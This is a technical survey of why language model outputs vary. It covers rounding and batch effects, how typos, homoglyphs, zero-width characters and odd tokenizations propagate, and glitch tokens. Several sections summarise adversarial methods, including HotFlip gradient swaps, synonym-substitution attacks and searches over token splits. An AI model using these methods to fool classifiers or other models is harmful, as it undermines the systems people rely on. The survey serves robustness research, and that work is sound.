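Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured the effect of batch size in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Changing the batch size altered the chosen token at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps, counted up to the point where two runs diverged.

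Almost all of the risk lies at small logit margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. In float16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and the margin was below 0.05 every time. Only 4.3% of all steps had margins that small. A separate comparison on one GPU shows how much the number format matters:

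| Format | Typical change in the margin | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 320 |

The rate also depends on text length and batch size. In bfloat16, a related model showed no batch effect on texts of 512 tokens. On texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none.

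Rounding error is more likely to change a long output than a short one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating as the model writes. However, Chu and colleagues tracked the vectors that attention stores for each token and found that the error stayed flat until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of about 40 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that long outputs are riskier mainly because they contain more steps at which a near-tie can occur. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, about 61% of 100-token outputs would stay the same, but fewer than 1% of 1,000-token outputs would.

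A change of wording often leaves the final answer intact. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that server load alone changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, or 2.5%. The effect can be larger for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. But AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. On a test of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. In float32, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and 0.1 points on the larger test.

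### The Jacobian and the directional condition number

How far a rounding error spreads depends on how steeply the model responds to its input. The Jacobian of a function is a table of its slopes, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

f(a, b) = (10a + b, a × b)

At a = 1 and b = 2, the outputs are 12 and 2, and the Jacobian J has the rows (10, 1) and (2, 1). For a direction v of length 1, the directional condition number is the length of J times v:

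κ(v) = ‖Jv‖₂ = the limit of ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂ ÷ ε as ε shrinks to zero

Raising a by 0.01 changes the outputs to 12.1 and 2.02. This change has length 0.102, so the condition number in that direction is 10.2. Raising b by 0.01 changes the outputs to 12.01 and 2.01, which gives a condition number of 1.41. Over all directions, the condition number ranges from 0.78 to 10.27, the two singular values of J.

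Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, use the steepest slope, L, to bound the error from rounding a function's input and output:

error ≤ L × u × ‖x‖ + u × ‖f(x)‖

Here u is the largest relative rounding error, about 0.00000006 in float32, and the formula leaves out terms of order u². In the example, the bound is about 0.000002. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives similar bounds for the parts of a transformer layer. Each part adds its own rounding error and multiplies the error in its input by a condition number.

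### Three regimes

In April 2026, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), measured these slopes in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in float32. They moved an input embedding a distance ε in a chosen direction and recorded how far the final vector moved, just before the model computes its logits. They describe three regimes, which depend on ε:

- Constant: the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays identical to the last digit.
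- Chaotic: the change alters how some intermediate results round. Rounding then determines how far the output moves, and the direction hardly matters.
- Signal-dominated: the change is large enough for the model's own slopes to determine the result. At ε = 0.1, directions with larger singular values moved the output further.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero, yet the output stayed constant up to a distance of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction.

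The researchers then moved the input in very small steps and divided each change in the final vector by the step's length. They used 100 prompts from each of two test sets for Llama and 10 from each for GPT-OSS.

| Model and prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Largest change in the final vector | Mean margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful requests | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
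| GPT-OSS-20B, factual questions | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.535 | 0.504 |

The final vector barely moved, even though the mean slope was in the millions. Suppose a series has 100 steps of length 10⁻¹², and only one of them changes the final vector, by 0.0001. The slope at that step is 0.0001 ÷ 10⁻¹², or 100 million, and the slope at every other step is zero. The median slope is therefore zero, and the mean is 1 million.

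The jump is much larger than the step because the step can push an intermediate result across a rounding boundary. That result then moves by the full gap between adjacent float32 values, however short the step was. Without rounding, a step of 10⁻¹⁰ would produce a change of only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, even at the steepest slope, 615.

The paper describes perturbations of about 10⁻¹⁴ as being at the scale of floating-point precision, but that does not fit float32, whose relative precision is about 10⁻⁷. Near 0.01, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁴ to one leaves it unchanged. Even a perturbation of total length 10⁻¹⁰, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, amounts to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per coordinate, which would change the stored value only of coordinates smaller than about 0.00003. Many of the steps probably altered few stored inputs or none, which would explain the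 medians of zero.

Two further results support the view that the measurement itself produced the huge slopes. When Islam and colleagues averaged over runs with a little added noise, their estimate for the steepest direction fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the true value of 615. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) measured slopes in Qwen2.5-0.5B using float64, a much more precise number format. Shorter steps made the estimates more accurate down to a length of about 0.000003. Below that, rounding became the main source of error, and the error grew in inverse proportion to the step length.

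Such small jumps can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues moved an embedding to a point where the two leading logits were almost equal, then tested a grid of points around it. The grid extended 10⁻⁸ in each direction, with points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. About 16% of neighbouring pairs of points had different winning tokens, and the winners formed some 800 separate patches. In exact arithmetic, a nearly straight line should divide an area this small, separating no more than about 0.5% of neighbouring pairs.

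Because the researchers constructed the tie, the experiment does not show how often such ties occur in ordinary text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed token in 32,640 float32 steps, which suggests that ties this close are rare. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains the high failure rates others have reported for groups of cooperating AI agents, but they did not test any such group.

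### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

In ordinary generation, choosing a token removes most small errors, because the model looks up the same embedding at the next step as long as the same token is chosen. Some newer methods skip this choice. In Soft Thinking, the next input is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times that of "no". A tiny change in the probabilities therefore changes the next input.

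Jones studied a simplified loop in which the model reads a fixed prompt followed by one such average, and the result replaces the average at the next step. When a model uses the same table for input and output vectors, the slope of the loop is

(1 ÷ T) × (covariance of the token embeddings) × (Jacobian of the network)

T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. The covariance measures how widely the embeddings of the likely tokens differ. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and large when the probability is spread over several tokens with dissimilar embeddings. Depending on the temperature and on a vector Jones added inside the network, the loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, meaning small differences kept growing. In one set of chaotic loops, differences typically grew by about 35% per step. At that rate, a float64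 rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ takes just over 100 steps to reach 0.01.

Jones ran 384 loops twice in float64, changing only how the GPU grouped them into batches. The text diverged in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of the 192 repeating ones. When he kept the batch shapes the same, every pair of runs was identical. In bfloat16, the initial differences were so large that the two runs diverged within two steps in nearly all loops, including the repeating ones.

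To see whether this affects answers, Jones gave 256 GSM8K problems to Qwen2.5-7B in batches of 16 and of 8:

| Method | Answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Soft Thinking | 21% |
| Soft Thinking, with both runs reading the same recorded vectors | 6% |
| Feeding back only the most probable token | 17.6% |
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 2.3% |

The drop from 21% to 6% shows that most of the changes depended on carrying differences from one step to the next. But 21% and 17.6% are too close to show that continuous vectors are worse than tokens. The Soft Thinking pipeline also solved only 22 to 30% of the problems, while ordinary decoding solved 89%. A model with no clear answer has more near-ties that rounding error can flip. For 6.2% of the problems, the batch size changed whether the answer was correct.

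Jones found a similar pattern in simple additions. At a temperature where one Qwen model solved 90 of 96 sums and another solved all 96, changing the batch altered no answers. At lower temperatures, where the procedure often failed, changing the batch altered more than half of the answers. In three reasoning models, 161 Soft Thinking answers changed, 158 of them on problems where at least one run reached its length limit. When both runs finished within the limit, only 3 of 480 answers changed.

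### Images that increase numerical error

Wong and colleagues searched for images that make rounding errors as large as possible. Rounding error grows with the size of a number, so they used the gradient to alter pixels in ways that enlarged the intermediate results throughout the model, without aiming for any particular wrong answer. With each pixel limited to a change of 16/255, the caption score of Idefics3-8B, a model that reads images and text, fell from 0.664 to 0.273. Random noise within the same limit lowered it only to 0.649.

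The evidence suggests that rounding caused little of this drop. In a separate test, the researchers made altered images for LLaVA-v1.5-7B running in float16, then gave them to the same model in bfloat16, float16 and float32. Its caption score fell from about 1.25 to 0.91 in all three, although float32 is thousands of times more precise than the others. On a question-answering test, float32 raised the score slightly, from 0.708 in float16 to 0.727. By enlarging the intermediate results, the researchers seem to have found directions in which small changes to the image greatly alter the output, and greater precision does not remove that sensitivity.

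### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Batch-invariant computation adds up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. One way is to cut long sums into pieces of a fixed length, so the number of pieces no longer depends on how busy the GPU is. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman were identical.

The first versions were slow. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Xin and colleagues' system, from November 2026, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using batch-invariant computation throughout that model's training and use, with little overhead. In vLLM, users still have to switch it on, according to the program's *batch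 invariance* documentation.

Consistent arithmetic also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and then trains on it. The programs used for generation and training often round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Thinking Machines and Xin and colleagues both found in experiments that training collapsed with mismatched arithmetic and stayed stable when the two programs matched exactly. Thinking Machines also kept training stable with a statistical correction for the mismatch.

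A server can vary the calculation in other ways, such as by reading a prompt in several chunks or reusing stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang still gave exactly the same logits despite such changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, including changes of batch. The paper's own system, which uses fixed calculation methods and comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons. A failure here means that the logits were not exactly identical, and most such differences would not change a token.

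Batch invariance makes a near-tie come out the same way each time, but it doesn't make the winning token a better choice, and different types of GPU can still produce different outputs. Yuan and colleagues reduced these hardware differences to under 3.4% of outputs by storing the model's parameters in bfloat16 and calculating in float32. Jones notes that in a chaotic feedback loop, any small difference that remains between two GPUs would generally grow as fast as one caused by the batch.

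## How do edits to the text reach the vectors, and do chosen edits beat random ones?

Even one wrong letter in the text usually replaces at least one token's embedding with another's, and it can also change how many embeddings the model receives. An edit to the text therefore can't make a change as small as rounding error, which moves a vector by a tiny fraction of the distance between two tokens' embeddings.

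### From one extra letter to two new tokens

The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenizers, then asked them simple questions in ordinary and altered spellings. One alteration was the old spelling "capitall", which most of the tokenizers split into "capit" and "all":

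| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | The | capital | of | France | is | |
| Old spelling | The | capit | all | of | France | is |

The extra letter has this effect because byte-pair encoding joins the most frequent pairs first. "All" is so common that the tokenizer forms it before it can form "capital", which leaves "capit" as a separate piece.

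These models follow the design of Llama-3.2-1B, whose embeddings are vectors of 2,048 numbers. One added letter replaces one of these vectors with two different ones and moves every later token one place to the right. The later tokens keep their embeddings, but attention carries the change into their activations.

A missing space can create a token that spans two words. When a typist omits the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the Llama-3.2 tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The token "ns" joins the last letter of "gün" to the first letter of "sayısı".

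However, the number of new tokens doesn't reliably predict how much harm an edit does. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" swaps one common token for another, but it made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly.

### Edits that a reader cannot see

Computers store each character as a number, and some characters with different numbers look the same on screen, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". These are called homoglyphs. Zero-width characters are invisible and only tell software how to join or separate letters. Either kind can change the tokens without changing what a reader sees.

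In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced the first "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Google Translate had translated the original word into Russian correctly, but it translated the altered one as the Russian word for "dad". One hidden change markedly worsened the performance of vulnerable systems at the time, and three broke most of them.

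The TokSuite models lost less accuracy, on average 11% of the original value with homoglyphs in English and 24% with zero-width characters in Farsi. They lost none with zero-width characters in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that Farsi is affected most because its normal spelling uses zero-width characters, so a misplaced one can disrupt both the spacing and the joining of letters. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Boucher and colleagues used a search program to find the most harmful changes, while native speakers wrote the TokSuite examples.

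The tokenizer determines whether a hidden character reaches the model. Two of the 14 tokenizers remove zero-width characters or convert them to standard ones. Eleven pass them on as tokens, and one, which reads raw bytes, turns each into three tokens. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact in real text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

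### The same text in unfamiliar pieces

A typo changes both the text and its tokens. To separate the two effects, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. A ten-letter word has nine gaps between letters, so it could be split in 2⁹, or 512, ways if every piece were in the vocabulary.

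Zheng and colleagues gave three models the questions from 20 tests, splitting the text either at random into smaller pieces or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

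These averages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model can keep part of its score by guessing. On hard science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the input was split into single characters. Guessing would give about 25%, since most of these questions have four options. But Qwen's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 86.4% to 83.8%, even though almost every embedding in the input was different.

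Splitting text into tokens in an unfamiliar way can even improve accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as in 1,000,000, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into characters raised accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

Much of a model's ability to cope with oddly split text comes from instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train it to answer requests. Before this stage, models given text split into single characters wrote garbled replies, such as "I aam glade tio hear". They still recognized the words, though. When asked to repeat an oddly split word, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time before tuning and 92.0% after it. Neither version could reliably tell an odd split from a real misspelling. The model scored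 48.2% on this task before tuning and 55.8% after it, and guessing would score 50%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that both the untuned and tuned models interpret the words correctly but treat them as misspelled. An untuned model continues a text in its existing style, including its mistakes, while a tuned model is trained to answer in clean prose however the question is written. When the researchers removed the formatting that separates question from answer during the tuning of a smaller Llama model, the share of correctly spelled words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%.

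### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a swap

The edits described so far were chosen without using the gradient. A text of 128 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 allows about 6.4 million single-token swaps, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effects of all possible swaps at once.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b moves that embedding from eₐ to e_b, so the loss should change by roughly

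estimated change = g · (e_b − eₐ)

One forward run and one backward run give the gradient g for every position. Estimating the effect of each possible swap then takes one dot product, which needs little compute. The method picks the swap with the highest estimate, or runs the model on a shortlist of the highest-scoring swaps to test them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and kept the ten most promising sets of changes at each step. The search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a story about the Soweto township from world news to science and technology. Random character changes succeeded less often. People's median accuracy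 at sorting the stories fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% when the text was altered.

The estimate uses only the slope at the starting point, but a swap moves the embedding to another token. In BERT-tiny, even the nearest token is typically 50 to 100 times as far away as the perturbations in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* could reach. For short moves, the estimate's error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

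Suppose that moving an embedding by x in one direction and y in another changes the loss by x + 0.5y − 0.6x² + 0.4y². The gradient at the start is (1, 0.5), and four candidate tokens turn out as follows:

| Candidate | Move (x, y) | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.00 | −0.40 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| D | (−0.5, 2) | 0.50 | 1.95 |

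The estimate is accurate for the nearby token C, but A has the highest estimate and lowers the loss. Testing the two tokens with the highest estimates would rule out A and select B. It would still miss D, the most harmful swap, because D's estimate is too low to make the top two.

### Substitutions that change the meaning

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words in film reviews, requiring each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They found adversarial examples for only 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Researchers later reported far higher success rates with other methods, mostly against classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Critics replied that many of the new words changed the text's meaning, in which case a new label may be correct.

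*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a review that praised a "surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler, a word-substitution program, changed the phrase to "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave TextFooler's changes an average of 3.28 for preserving meaning, where 4 means "agree". When the researchers tightened the limits on similarity and grammar to match human judgement, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

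Hauser, Meng and colleagues examined four such programs in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). TextFooler picks words with similar vectors, and PWWS takes synonyms from a dictionary. BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence, but these may not mean the same as the original word. People judged single swaps in context, and the third column shows how many swaps had an average score above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

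| Program | Success rate on Yelp reviews | Single swaps that preserved meaning | Estimated successes that preserved meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 92% | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 93% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 32% | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is an estimate because most successes involved several swaps. If each swap has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that three independent swaps all preserve it is 0.24³, or 1.4%. The swaps are not independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that assuming independence makes the estimate too high, if anything.

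The result also depends on what the judges have to decide. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced one of the four programs, reports that human evaluators found most of the meaning preserved. Hauser and colleagues suspect that judges who compare two long texts overlook a few changed words, so their study highlighted the changes. *Double Perturbation* (2021) asked only whether people saw the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap. This is a milder standard, because a swap can change what a review says while preserving its sentiment. People saw the same sentiment for 85% of original texts and 71% of texts on which the classifier was vulnerable.

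*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% by replacing fewer than 5% of words. The method searched for a small harmful perturbation of the embeddings, replaced each altered vector with the nearest token from a list of words with similar meanings, and repeated these two steps a set number of times. In a complaint about sales staff, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed BERT's rating from the most negative to the most positive.

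### Six kinds of corruption, followed through the model

In September 2026, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared the effects of different edits inside language models as well as on their output. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and 300 passages from Wikipedia. They corrupted the passages in six ways:

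- random characters in place of some characters
- neighbouring keys on the keyboard in place of some characters
- random vocabulary entries in place of some tokens
- random words in place of some words
- dictionary synonyms in place of some words
- shuffled tokens within one stretch of text

The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on uncorrupted text. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's own continuation changed at the 5% rate, as a share of its length.

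| Corruption | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% | Continuation changed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 | 54% |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 | 51% |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 | 18% |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 | 21% |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 | 11% |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 | 13% |

The loss is an average of −log(probability), so a rise from 3.92 to 6.10 means the typical probability of a token fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. Substituting synonyms at the same rate lowered it only to 1.5%.

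Random characters look worst at 5% partly because their rate is per character, while the rate for random tokens is per token. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error. Random characters at 5% therefore damage about as many words as random tokens at a much higher rate. At 30%, random tokens gave a higher loss, 8.57.

The loss also seems to include the model's predictions of the corrupted tokens. No model could predict a random token, so part of the increase would occur even if the model understood the rest of the passage perfectly. Including these tokens may also explain why the loss for random characters falls as corruption rises from 30% to 50%, since heavily corrupted text breaks into very short tokens and there are fewer of those to choose from.

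Chan and colleagues compared activations layer by layer using centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of activations differ only in rotation and overall scale. Random characters and typos reduced this similarity most, and shuffling reduced it least. They also used each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the activations locally occupy. At higher corruption rates, character errors lowered this number in the early layers, while random tokens raised it the most.

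The similarity results are harder to interpret when an edit shifts the positions of tokens. If a typo adds two tokens, the fortieth position holds different words in the two versions, and the similarity score falls even if the model has processed every word normally. Only the random-token and shuffling edits keep the number of tokens the same.

The last measurements concerned attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 of them. Some, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In all six corruptions, the more strongly a head did this, the more its attention tended to spread out over other tokens.

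Chan and colleagues also ran the model on corrupted text while replacing one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Restoring the heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to repaired the most damage. Across the 144 heads, the rank correlation between copying and repair of the loss was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling, after controlling for each head's layer and the size of its weights. The correlation does not show that copying repairs the damage, since these heads may have more influence in general.

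The two model families did not differ consistently. At a 30% rate, random tokens raised the average loss by 0.86 less in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, but shuffling raised it by 0.30 more. Because the families use different tokenizers, their losses per token are not strictly comparable.

### Chosen tokens against random tokens

To compare chosen and random edits, Chan and colleagues picked positions at random and used HotFlip to choose the replacement tokens. At each position, they shortlisted the 50 tokens with the highest estimated increase in loss, ran the model with each one and kept the token that raised the loss most. If none raised it, they left the original token in place. As a control, they put a random token at every position that HotFlip had changed.

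| Model | Chosen, 5% | Random, 5% | Chosen, 30% | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

Chosen tokens raised the loss more than random ones in every model and at both rates. They also changed more of the models' continuations, about 25% against 18% at the lower rate. But the advantage is modest: in the smallest GPT-2, chosen tokens raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random ones. In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, by comparison, a chosen change to 4,096 coordinates has 64 times the effect of a random one. A token swap can't follow the gradient exactly, and even a random swap is a large jump.

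Most of HotFlip's advantage over random tokens seems to come from testing many candidates, which the random control did not do, and only a small part from the gradient. In a separate test at the 30% rate, random tokens reached a loss of 8.52, while HotFlip reached 8.91 with a shortlist of one token and 11.65 with a shortlist of 100. A fairer control would test 50 random tokens at each position and keep the one that raises the loss most.

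Chosen edits can beat random ones by far more when the search targets a particular answer. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how a question was split into tokens without changing its text. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. It got 94% right with the usual split and about 64% with random splits. They then repeatedly tried slightly different splits and kept whichever most favoured a wrong answer over the right one. This search cut accuracy to 6.1%.

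Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to tokenization, and fine-tuning on text split in only one way may have made the model more fragile. With random splits, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning lost about 14 percentage points on the same task, but only 2 to 7 points on six general multiple-choice tests.

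## Why do some vocabulary entries break a model?

Some vocabulary entries cause a model to make errors even when the input contains no misspelling or deliberately harmful edit. The tokenizer correctly turns a string into a single token, but the model responds as if the input were something else. These entries, called glitch tokens, became widely known in early 2023, after two researchers found them by accident (Rumbelow and Watkins, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023).

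### Strings that GPT models could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters of similar vectors. To see what each cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. They kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of each token).

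When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 replied to such requests with excuses, insults or the spelling of an unrelated word. Its answers also varied under greedy decoding. The researchers guessed that the leading logits were almost tied, so that rounding errors determined the output.

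The odd tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257, and the researchers suggested that this closeness might make a token hard for a model to repeat. They tested three models by giving each one three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy.

| Model | Average distance from the centre, all tokens | Distance of typical glitch tokens | Glitch tokens copied | Nonsense strings copied |
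|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | 1.5 | 18 of 85 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | 3.3 | 43 of 85 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every random string of letters and digits, so unfamiliar text is not the problem. It could copy these strings because the tokenizer builds them from short, common tokens that the model has learned well. In GPT2-xl, the glitch tokens lay unusually far from the centre and the model copied more of them, but three models are too few to establish a link between distance and copying.

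A commenter on the first report replied that GPT-2's embeddings were a poor guide to GPT-3. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same table to look up input tokens and to compute the output logits. The commenter believed that GPT-3 has two separate tables, as GPT-J does. When a token never occurs in the training data, training affects the two tables very differently.

The input embedding of a token changes only when the token appears in the text. If it never does, the vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which makes parameters slightly smaller at every step. The output vector changes at every step, because the model gives every token some probability. When a token is not the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output vector is

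(probability given to the token) × (final vector)

Each training step moves an unused token's output vector a little in the opposite direction. All unused tokens receive nearly the same series of updates, so their output vectors end up pointing the same way. With tied embeddings, these updates also determine the input vectors. The clusters in GPT-2 therefore partly reflect how the model learned never to output these tokens, and are weaker evidence of how it processes them as input. GPT-J's glitch tokens, at about 6% of the average distance from the centre, look more like vectors that training barely changed. The reply does not explain why the two GPT-2 models differ.

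### A vocabulary built from different data

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's, it gets its own vocabulary entry but almost no training. Willison describes a likely example in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, where GPT-4 read the token " davidjl" as "jndl" or "jspb". The name probably belongs to davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum whose members count upwards together. Such posts would make a username very common in a tokenizer's data, but developers have good reason to leave them out of the model's training data.

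*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) compared models that share a vocabulary and found evidence that tokens can end up under-trained when the tokenizer and the model learn from different text. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and model learned from the same text, and only 10 of the model's 993 most suspicious tokens proved badly under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but learned from other data, and 178 of 993 were badly under-trained. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 such tokens out of 999, compared with 67 in GPT-2 XL. These models differ in other ways too, but OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in it. The rarer a token was, the more its vectors resembled those of unused tokens.

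Byte-pair encoding adds to the problem by keeping the intermediate pieces it creates. To build " TheNitromeFan", it first builds " TheNitrome", which stays in the vocabulary. Whenever the full username appears, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears in training. A single document can also create an entry. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to one file that repeated a very long variable name.

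Unlike an adversarial example, a glitch token requires no optimisation. An adversarial perturbation moves a vector that the model has learned to interpret, whereas a glitch token's vector comes unaltered from the embedding table, but the model never properly learned it. An adversary can use a glitch token on purpose, and a user can trigger one accidentally by typing a product name.

### Finding under-trained tokens

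Testing every vocabulary entry takes a long time, so Land and Bartolo used the model's parameters to decide which tokens to test. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each token to text and back again. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original one, so the method sets it aside. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. For models with separate tables, the measure is the L2 norm of the input embedding, and the shortest vectors are the most suspicious. For models with tied embeddings, the method averages the output vectors of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders. It then ranks each token by the cosine similarity of its vector to this average.
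3. Take the top 2% and give the model prompts that would make it repeat any normal token. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo confirmed 191 as under-trained. The shortlist, which was the top 2% of tokens, contained 175 of these and missed 16. Across models, the method typically confirmed 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. It found 20 such tokens in Llama-2-7B and 556 in Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

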